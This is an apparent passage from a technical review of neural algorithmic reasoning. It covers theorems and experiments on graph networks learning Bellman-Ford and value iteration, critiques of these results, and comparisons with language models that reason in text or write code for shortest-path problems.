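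The proof counts nonzero parameters. It first shows that $mL + mK + K$ are enough to carry out Bellman-Ford perfectly, and then that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs well. A single edge of weight 1 requires a nonzero parameter in every layer of every update network, or $mL$ in all. Another training graph forces $K$ of the rounds to use both the neighbour's distance and the edge weight, which takes $mK + K$ more. One extra nonzero parameter would add $\eta$ to the loss, which is more than the allowed $\epsilon$, so a network with a nearly optimal loss must have exactly the minimum number.

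With so few parameters, each useful round reduces to a simple form with two unknown numbers:

$$h_v \leftarrow \mu \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(h_u + \nu\, w_{uv}\big)$$

The paths with different weights then force $\mu$ and $\nu$ to values that reproduce Bellman-Ford. The theorem also avoids the problem that Yehudai and colleagues identified, in which a network is perfect on small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on large ones. Such a network needs additional parameters to produce its wrong behaviour, and the penalty rules them out.

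Ordinary training doesn't meet several of the theorem's assumptions. The number of nonzero parameters changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and nobody has proved that training comes close enough to the lowest loss. Standard executors also don't train on these special paths. The theorem covers Bellman-Ford. It covers Dijkstra's algorithm only in the sense that both algorithms compute the same distances.

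### Testing the sparsity penalty

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the penalty on the number of nonzero parameters with one on the sum of their absolute values, which gradient descent can reduce. They trained a network with two rounds of message passing on two steps of Bellman-Ford, adding eight more small paths to make training easier. On a varied test set with graphs of up to 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The parameters also settled into the expected pattern, in which the first round multiplied distances and edge weights by the same number and the second round undid the multiplication.

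They then tested larger random graphs with an average degree of 5. They ran the network once to imitate two steps and three times in succession to imitate six. The table gives the average relative errors.

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
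| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

The six-step results are more informative than the two-step results because only about 30 nodes in a 1,000-node graph of this kind are within two hops of the source, so a two-step test hardly involves long paths. Errors grew three- to fivefold between two and six steps without the penalty, but stayed below half a percent with it.

Still, six steps are few, and errors compound over longer routes. A route of 100 hops would need 50 runs of the two-step network, and if each run made distances 1% too long, the final distance would be 64% too long. An error of 0.4% can also lead to the wrong path when two paths are almost equally long. The penalty produces a good approximation of Bellman-Ford, while the discrete network's additions are exact apart from rounding.

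### Which other algorithms a low loss can guarantee

Nerem and colleagues extended the approach to other algorithms in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* Their general theorem has two main requirements. First, similar inputs must lead to similar outputs, for both the algorithm and the network. Second, every possible graph, of any size, must be close to a graph in some finite training set, under a suitable measure of distance.

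The proof compares a new graph $x$ with the closest training graph $x_i$. If $f$ is the network and $f^*$ the algorithm, then

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small because $x$ is close to $x_i$ and neither function changes quickly. For example, if neither output can change by more than twice the distance between two graphs, and $x$ is within 0.01 of $x_i$, each of these two terms is at most 0.02. If the training error is at most 0.01, the total error is then at most 0.05. A penalty during training keeps the network's output from changing too quickly from one graph to another.

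Nerem and colleagues proved that networks using a mean, maximum, minimum or suitably normalised sum meet these requirements. Networks using an ordinary sum don't, because the sum can compute a node's degree. Degrees have no upper limit, so no finite set of training graphs can include values close to every possible degree. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that networks using sums failed more often than those using averages, which is consistent with the theorem, although the theorem doesn't prove that sums must fail.

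The number of message-passing rounds must stay fixed as the graph grows. This matters little for PageRank, which scores the importance of web pages, because with the usual damping factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 1% on a graph of any size. Shortest paths need more rounds on deeper graphs. The theorem therefore guarantees $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford on arbitrarily large graphs, but those steps may not find every shortest path in a deep graph.

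The theorem also applies to dynamic programs with a limited number of stages, such as the knapsack problem with a fixed number of items. Minimum spanning trees need a more expressive network than standard message passing, and the result covers only the total weight of the tree, not the edges that Prim's algorithm selects. Nerem and colleagues also do not prove that a network follows the order of steps in Dijkstra's algorithm.

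For Bellman-Ford, they reduced the training set to $K+1$ paths and replaced the count of nonzero parameters with a weighted sum of absolute values. If $\epsilon < 1/2$, a network with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum then computes a distance $x$ to within $\epsilon(x+1)$. The new penalty suits gradient descent, but the network must have exactly $K$ rounds, and the training weights grow exponentially with $K$.

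Nerem and colleagues tested two and three steps of Bellman-Ford on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. In one comparison of penalties, the error with the new penalty was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. An ordinary sum of absolute values gave errors between 0.005 and 0.006, so the new penalty's weighting helped but wasn't essential. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee that gradient descent will reach a suitable solution. Their theorem also doesn't provide a general way to find the training graphs, which are specified only in the Bellman-Ford result.

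### Learning single instructions

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* contains a theorem about training networks to execute entire graph algorithms. Fetrat Qharabagh and three co-authors break an algorithm into instructions for a single node and use each instruction as one training example, instead of training on graphs or traces.

A node's state is a string of bits divided into blocks, with separate sections for private computation and for messages. Each instruction specifies which bits the node should set when a particular pattern appears in a particular block. For example, an instruction might copy a stored bit into an outgoing message. At each step, the node combines the results of all the instructions that match its state.

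Each node receives the sum of its neighbours' messages. To keep the messages separate, each node writes only in its assigned slot of the message section, and any two nodes within two hops of each other use different slots. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, $D^2 + 1$ slots are enough. The five-node graph, with a maximum degree of 3, would need at most ten.

Many copies of a small network, each starting from different random parameters, learn the same instructions. After training, every node averages their predictions and rounds each bit to 0 or 1. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, as in the work of Xu and colleagues. For infinitely wide networks, the theory gives the average prediction after training, which is on the correct side of the rounding threshold for every bit. With enough copies, the measured average is on the same side with probability as close to 1 as desired.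 Rounding then removes the remaining error before the next step.

The table gives the results for four algorithms, leaving out constant factors. In it, $l$ is the number of bits per variable, $n$ is the number of nodes, and $d$ is the largest number of hops between any two nodes. Message flooding passes a message from node to node until every node has it.

| Algorithm | Training examples | Steps in use | What must have an upper limit |
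|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | $l D^2$ | $D^2 d$ | Degree |
| Breadth-first search | $l D^3$ | $n(lD + ld + D^2 d)$ | Degree, number of nodes |
| Depth-first search | $l D^3$ | $nD(l + D^2)$ | Degree, number of nodes |
| Bellman-Ford | $l D^2$ | $n^2(lD + ld + D^2 d)$ | Degree, number of nodes, path length |

The training sets are small, but the runs can be extremely long. A square grid of 1,600 nodes has $D = 4$ and $d = 78$, and numbering its nodes takes at least 11 bits. The formula for Bellman-Ford gives about 5.5 billion steps, whereas the classical algorithm may need fewer than 100 rounds on this grid. The network works bit by bit, and information that an ordinary program reads from shared memory has to travel through the graph.

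Fetrat Qharabagh and co-authors trained networks only on message flooding, because the other algorithms needed too much computation. Accuracy on all trees with seven nodes rose to 100% as the number of copies increased. The theoretical bounds require thousands of copies even when $l$ or $D$ is below 10, though far fewer were enough in practice. For breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford, they checked only that the instructions are correct.

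Ordinary training meets almost none of these assumptions. Real networks have finite width and learn in finite steps, usually from whole traces and as a single copy. The degree limit also excludes graph families whose hubs or communities grow with the graph.

Dijkstra's algorithm isn't one of the four. A more general theorem in the same work covers every algorithm that nodes can run by exchanging messages with their neighbours, as long as degree, memory and message size are bounded. A distributed version of Dijkstra's algorithm could meet these conditions, but someone would first have to write its instructions. Of this group, only the discrete network has so far both learned Dijkstra's algorithm by ordinary gradient descent and passed a check that applies to graphs of every size.

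## Choosing between a learned solver, a language model and the classical algorithm

On a graph with 1,600 nodes and 8,000 weighted edges, Dijkstra's algorithm with a heap takes on the order of 100,000 operations, roughly the total number of nodes and edges multiplied by the logarithm of the number of nodes. A processor that connects all pairs of nodes sends about 2.6 million messages per step, or about 4 billion over the algorithm's 1,600 steps. A processor that uses only the graph's edges sends 16,000 messages per step, one in each direction along each edge, or about 26 million over the same 1,600 steps.

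Computing a message also takes far more arithmetic than comparing two numbers. With 128 numbers per node, multiplying a node's vector by one learned matrix takes 16,384 multiplications. Even if the processor needs only one such product per node and step, the full run takes about 42 billion multiplications. A GPU does many of them at once, so the gap in running time is smaller than the gap in operation counts, but the 1,600 steps still have to run one after another.

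Imitating Bellman-Ford takes much less computation on a shallow graph. If no shortest path has more than 20 hops, 20 rounds are enough, and they take 320,000 messages. But the classical algorithm also needs at most 20 rounds, and it does only one addition and one comparison where the processor computes a whole vector.

On a clean graph, a learned executor is slower than the algorithm it imitates, and few executors are guaranteed to give a correct answer.

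### Noisy inputs and end-to-end training

Suppose a network estimates travel costs from aerial photographs and passes one number per road to Dijkstra's algorithm. If it estimated S–A in the five-node graph as 2.8 instead of 4, A would point to S rather than B, because the path through B has length 3. The algorithm's input would not show that the 2.8 was doubtful. Veličković and Blundell argued that a learned executor should cope better because it receives a vector for each edge, which can hold more than a single estimate.

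Training is also harder with a classical algorithm in the middle. A small change in one road's weight usually leaves the best route unchanged, but at some threshold the route changes abruptly, so an error in the route gives gradient descent no information about which road weight to adjust. An executor's pointer probabilities change smoothly, so a designer can train the photograph network from correct routes alone. The designer can also reuse the same frozen processor in several larger networks.

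Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, tested these ideas on games and control tasks. The classical method for planning in such tasks is value iteration, which computes how much future reward a player can expect from each state $s$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. As in Bellman-Ford, each update computes candidate values for a state from its neighbours' values and keeps the best one. But a player still learning a game doesn't know the rewards or the probabilities.

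XLVIN, a system by Deac and colleagues, turns the current state into a vector and predicts the vectors of the states each action would lead to. These predictions form a small tree. A frozen processor, trained beforehand to imitate value iteration on random graphs, then runs over the tree. Deac and colleagues compared XLVIN with ATreeC, which builds a similar tree but predicts single numbers for rewards and values, and with PPO, a standard learning method without a planning component. They allowed very little practice. Higher scores are better.

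| Task | Practice runs | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot | 100 | −500.0 | −500.0 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar | 100 | −200.0 | −200.0 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

On Acrobot and MountainCar, both competing methods stayed at the lowest possible score. In a separate test on random problems with known solutions, Deac and colleagues added noise to the inputs. Exact value iteration did better without noise, but the learned processor soon overtook it as the noise grew. The comparison may favour the processor, because independent errors in a vector's many entries can partly cancel out, unlike an error in a single number.

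### The Cambridge test of the field's claims

The advantage over ATreeC seemed to confirm that passing single numbers to an algorithm is a bottleneck. Ong (2023) examined that claim more systematically in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, a Cambridge technical report (UCAM-CL-TR-990) that began as an undergraduate dissertation.

Ong rebuilt XLVIN and trained each version 20 times on Acrobot. Under the original training schedule, the results were too variable to show whether XLVIN or PPO was better. With ten passes over each batch of experience instead of one, a random XLVIN run had about an 80% chance of beating a random PPO run. Ong then removed only the processor. The full version had only a 51% chance of beating the reduced one, so imitating value iteration contributed almost nothing. XLVIN has more layers than the PPO network, which may explain its lead. A small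 default network from a standard software library had a 73% chance of beating XLVIN. Ong didn't repeat the experiments on Atari games, where Deac and colleagues had also reported gains.

A second experiment used terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network sees a picture of a map divided into square tiles and has to predict, for every tile, the predecessor on the shortest path from the top left corner. It trains on maps of 12 by 12 tiles and also faces maps of 18 by 18. An image network extracts features of the terrain, and a module in the middle does the path-finding. Ong compared several such modules:

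- the exact Bellman-Ford algorithm, which receives one estimated cost per edge and passes gradients back to the image network
- a processor trained to imitate Bellman-Ford and then frozen
- the same processor, but with further training on the maps
- a graph network of the same kind that starts from random parameters and trains only on the maps

Both the exact algorithm and the frozen processor clearly beat an ordinary image network, which supports the claim that algorithmic structure helps. But the frozen processor did not clearly beat the exact algorithm on either map size, contrary to the bottleneck argument. Further training improved the processor, but the network that had never imitated an algorithm did at least as well. Evidently the message-passing structure helped, rather than having learned Bellman-Ford beforehand.

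Ong suspected that a graph network benefits from running many slightly different calculations in parallel, and tested this by running many copies of Bellman-Ford at once. Each distance and edge weight becomes a vector, and the usual update rule applies to every entry separately. The image network learns a different set of costs for each copy, and a final layer combines the results. On maps where any shortest path counted as correct, this module beat the single copy and the frozen processor by a wide margin. It matched the best trained networks on small maps and beat them on large ones. When the task also required a fixed rule for breaking ties, some copies received artificial costs that increased steadily across or down the map, apparently to record each tile's position.

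The models that used Bellman-Ford itself also trained faster than the other two. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 9.2 seconds with one copy of the algorithm, 11.4 with many copies, 42.5 with the frozen processor and 51.4 with the graph network that started from random parameters.

This is strong evidence against the bottleneck claim for shortest paths on maps, but it covers only one algorithm and one kind of graph. The game's terrain also determines each tile's cost quite clearly, so a single number may lose less information here than it would with unreliable sensors. Ong acknowledges that the success of the parallel copies doesn't prove that ordinary graph networks work the same way.

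### Blood vessels in the brain

For some problems, the classical algorithm cannot run because one of its inputs is missing. *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković, 2023) studies one such problem, which is to classify each blood vessel in a network the size of a mouse brain's as a capillary, vein or artery, given only the vessel's length, its curvature and the straight-line distance between its ends.

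The classes differ in how much blood a vessel can carry, which the data don't include.

 The algorithm that Numeroso and colleagues chose, Ford-Fulkerson, computes the maximum flow through a network but needs to know each edge's capacity.

They first trained an executor on artificial 16-node graphs with known capacities. It learned to predict both the maximum flow and the minimum cut, which is the set of edges with the least total capacity whose removal separates the source from the destination. The cut's capacity equals the maximum flow, so its edges form the bottleneck. On 64-node graphs, learning both rather than the flow alone reduced the average error in the total flow from 7.86 to 0.34.

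They then froze the processor and trained new encoders for length, distance and curvature on a synthetic vessel network of 3,159 nodes. They ran one step of the executor on three real networks and gave the resulting vectors to a separate classifier as extra features. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the three classes so that capillaries, which make up 95% of vessels, don't dominate.

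| Edges in the network | No extra features | Node2Vec features | Executor, flow only | Executor, flow and cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 81.8% | 84.8% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| 3.1 million | 68.6% | 68.6% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| 5.8 million | 59.3% | 67.4% | 67.7% | 68.1% |

Node2Vec is a general method that uses random walks to describe a node's surroundings. Although it trained on the real networks and the executor did not, the executor's features did slightly better, by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

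*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a sign that executors can in principle scale to inputs 180,000 times larger than those in training. The result is weak evidence that executors run algorithms correctly at that size, because the executor ran for only one step and the score measures how well another network classifies vessels, not whether any flow is correct. The table also lacks a version with an untrained processor, the control that was so informative in Ong's experiments.

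### "Why not just run the algorithm?"

By 2026, some researchers in the field were asking for stricter justification. The position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 4 March 2026) defines a neural algorithmic reasoning system as a network that learns to carry out an algorithmic procedure through its own internal computation, without calling an external algorithm. The network's design or training must also favour algorithm-like behaviour. Ong's parallel copies of Bellman-Ford fall outside this definition because they execute a fixed algorithm.

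He and colleagues want every paper in the field to answer the question "why not just run the algorithm?" with experimental evidence. They think a learned executor makes sense when inputs are noisy or incomplete, when the goal is given only as examples or preferences, or when the same kind of problem recurs, such as deliveries among a fixed set of addresses. They advise against one when a classical method is already efficient or when a user needs proof that the answer is optimal. If the only aim is to pass gradients through an algorithm, they recommend existing techniques that do so directly.

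On theory, they ask for proofs that a low training loss implies correct execution and that gradient descent reaches such a loss, as well as bounds on how errors build up over many steps. A network's running time should grow no faster than the algorithm's, unless some other benefit makes up for it. A Dijkstra executor that sends messages along edges does not meet this requirement on clean graphs, because its message count grows with the number of nodes times the number of edges.

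He et al. criticize benchmarks because most measure only the accuracy of the final output on larger graphs. They would also vary sparsity, the number of reasoning steps and the input format, and report running time, training cost and how often an answer breaks a hard constraint. They also call for comparisons with the strongest rival methods, and suggest the Warcraft maps as one possible test. Ong's early results for that case are not encouraging for frozen executors.

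### Language models trained on traces

A language model can take a graph as text, so it doesn't need a special encoder and decoder for each algorithm. In 2024, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* tested this by training Gemma 2B, a small language model, on written-out traces of all 30 CLRS algorithms. The model had no access to a code interpreter, and an answer counted only if the whole final output was correct. It did well on problems close in size to those it was trained on but, in the paper's words, language models "barely extrapolate at all". Assigning random position numbers to the words helped, though the benefit soon faded on longer inputs.

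The paper attributes this to the fact that a language model has to produce its output one piece at a time, while a graph network can update every node at once. The text format may also have contributed, since it leaves out most of the algorithm's state.

Bounsi and colleagues combined a language model with a learned solver in a system called TransNAR. A transformer with 70 million parameters receives the problem as text, while the frozen triples network of Ibarz and colleagues processes it as a graph. Between its own layers, the transformer uses attention to access the graph network's node and edge vectors. After training on problems of sizes 4 to 8 and 12, TransNAR beat the transformer alone on most algorithms at sizes 10 and 14, by more than 20 percentage points in several of the eight algorithm classes.

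The transformer alone often produced outputs of the wrong length, and part of this gain came from the graph vectors making that error less common. The combination did not beat the transformer on four tasks that involve finding a position in a list, such as binary search. Going from 12 items to 14 is also a small extrapolation. The greatest practical obstacle is that TransNAR needs each problem as a graph as well as in text, and anyone who has the graph can run the classical algorithm on it.

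More recently, Cheng and Zhang (2026) questioned whether written traces are the right thing to learn from. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, they trained five versions of a small transformer to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. The correct node was 3 to 6 hops away in the training problems and 7 to 12 in the test problems. One version wrote out the path before answering. Two others, called latent models, passed a vector through six steps without producing any text, and learned only from the problem text and the final answer.

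Every version except the one with no extra thinking steps did well at the training depths. On the deeper problems, the latent models were the most accurate and the version that wrote out its path was the least accurate. To find out why, Cheng and Zhang changed the graphs slightly. They found that the path-writing model tended to choose its first step by how many edges entered and left each neighbour, a shortcut that happened to work on the training graphs. The same changes had little effect on the latent models.

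They also tested the latent model that had to answer from its six vectors alone, by replacing one of these vectors with a vector from a graph in which two edges had traded endpoints. The answer often switched to match the other graph. Changes close to the starting node took effect in early steps and changes further away only in later ones, as expected of a search spreading outward. Since six steps were enough for paths of up to 12 hops, a single step must sometimes cover more than one hop.

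The result agrees with the evidence that graph networks can learn better methods when they don't have to follow hints. But every test graph has only 28 nodes, so the experiment shows generalisation to deeper searches, not to larger graphs. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether large pretrained models behave the same way.

### Reasoning in text and writing code

A general-purpose language model can work through a graph problem in words or write a program that solves it. *GraphSkill* (2026) treats these as separate categories, and the two approaches' results differ so much that a single score for "language models" would mean little.

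*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, February 2026) found that the accuracy of models that reason in words fell below 50% once graphs had more than 120 nodes. The models carried out steps incorrectly and lost track of earlier results, and much of their reasoning went to checks that rarely improved the answer. Stronger models have come out since, so the limit is probably higher now.

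A language model's accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the graph, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm returns the same distances whatever the format. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 24 kinds of graph problem in four formats, including plain sentences and a table of connections. Accuracy depended strongly on the format, and the best format varied with the graph and the model. The effect was weaker but still present in the strongest reasoning models.

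Length also makes it hard for a language model to work through an algorithm in words. Writing the list of pointers after each step of Dijkstra's algorithm on 1,600 nodes would take 2.56 million entries. A model that writes code instead needs only a few dozen lines for a graph of any size, and the program can read the graph from a file.

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (August 2026) compares language models with graph networks on 70 tasks, counting only answers that are exactly right. Language models that wrote code scored 61.1%, graph networks trained separately for each task scored 45.5%, and language models that reasoned in text scored 39.3%. Writing code scored highest at every graph size. Graph networks outperformed text reasoning mainly on medium and large graphs.

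The programs could call exact algorithms but scored only 61.1%. Many of the benchmark's tasks combine several graph problems into one, so a program can run without error and still solve the wrong problem. Finding a shortest path is much simpler, and textbook algorithms are very common in public code, which is partly why the CLRS-Text paper switched off code interpreters.

Users can also check a shortest-path answer without trusting its source. They follow the pointers to get a distance $d_v$ for every node, then test whether $d_v \le d_u + w_{uv}$ in both directions along every edge. If all weights are positive and every test succeeds, all the paths are shortest. In the five-node graph, a pointer from A to S gives A a distance of 4, but the test fails on the edge from B because 1 + 2 is less than 4. On the graph with 8,000 edges, the check takes 16,000 comparisons. It also works for a learned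 executor, but it requires the true weights, which Dijkstra's algorithm could have used too.

### A short decision guide

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The graph and its weights are known | The classical algorithm |
| The problem comes as a description in words | A language model that writes code, with a check of the result |
| The graph is small and running code is impossible | A language model that reasons in text, with a check of the result |
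| A network has to estimate the weights, and correct routes are available for training | Bellman-Ford inside the network, preferably in many parallel copies |
| An essential input is missing, or the algorithm fits the problem only loosely | A learned executor, compared with an untrained graph network of the same design |
| A network has to execute an algorithm exactly on graphs of any size | A discrete executor whose transitions someone has verified |
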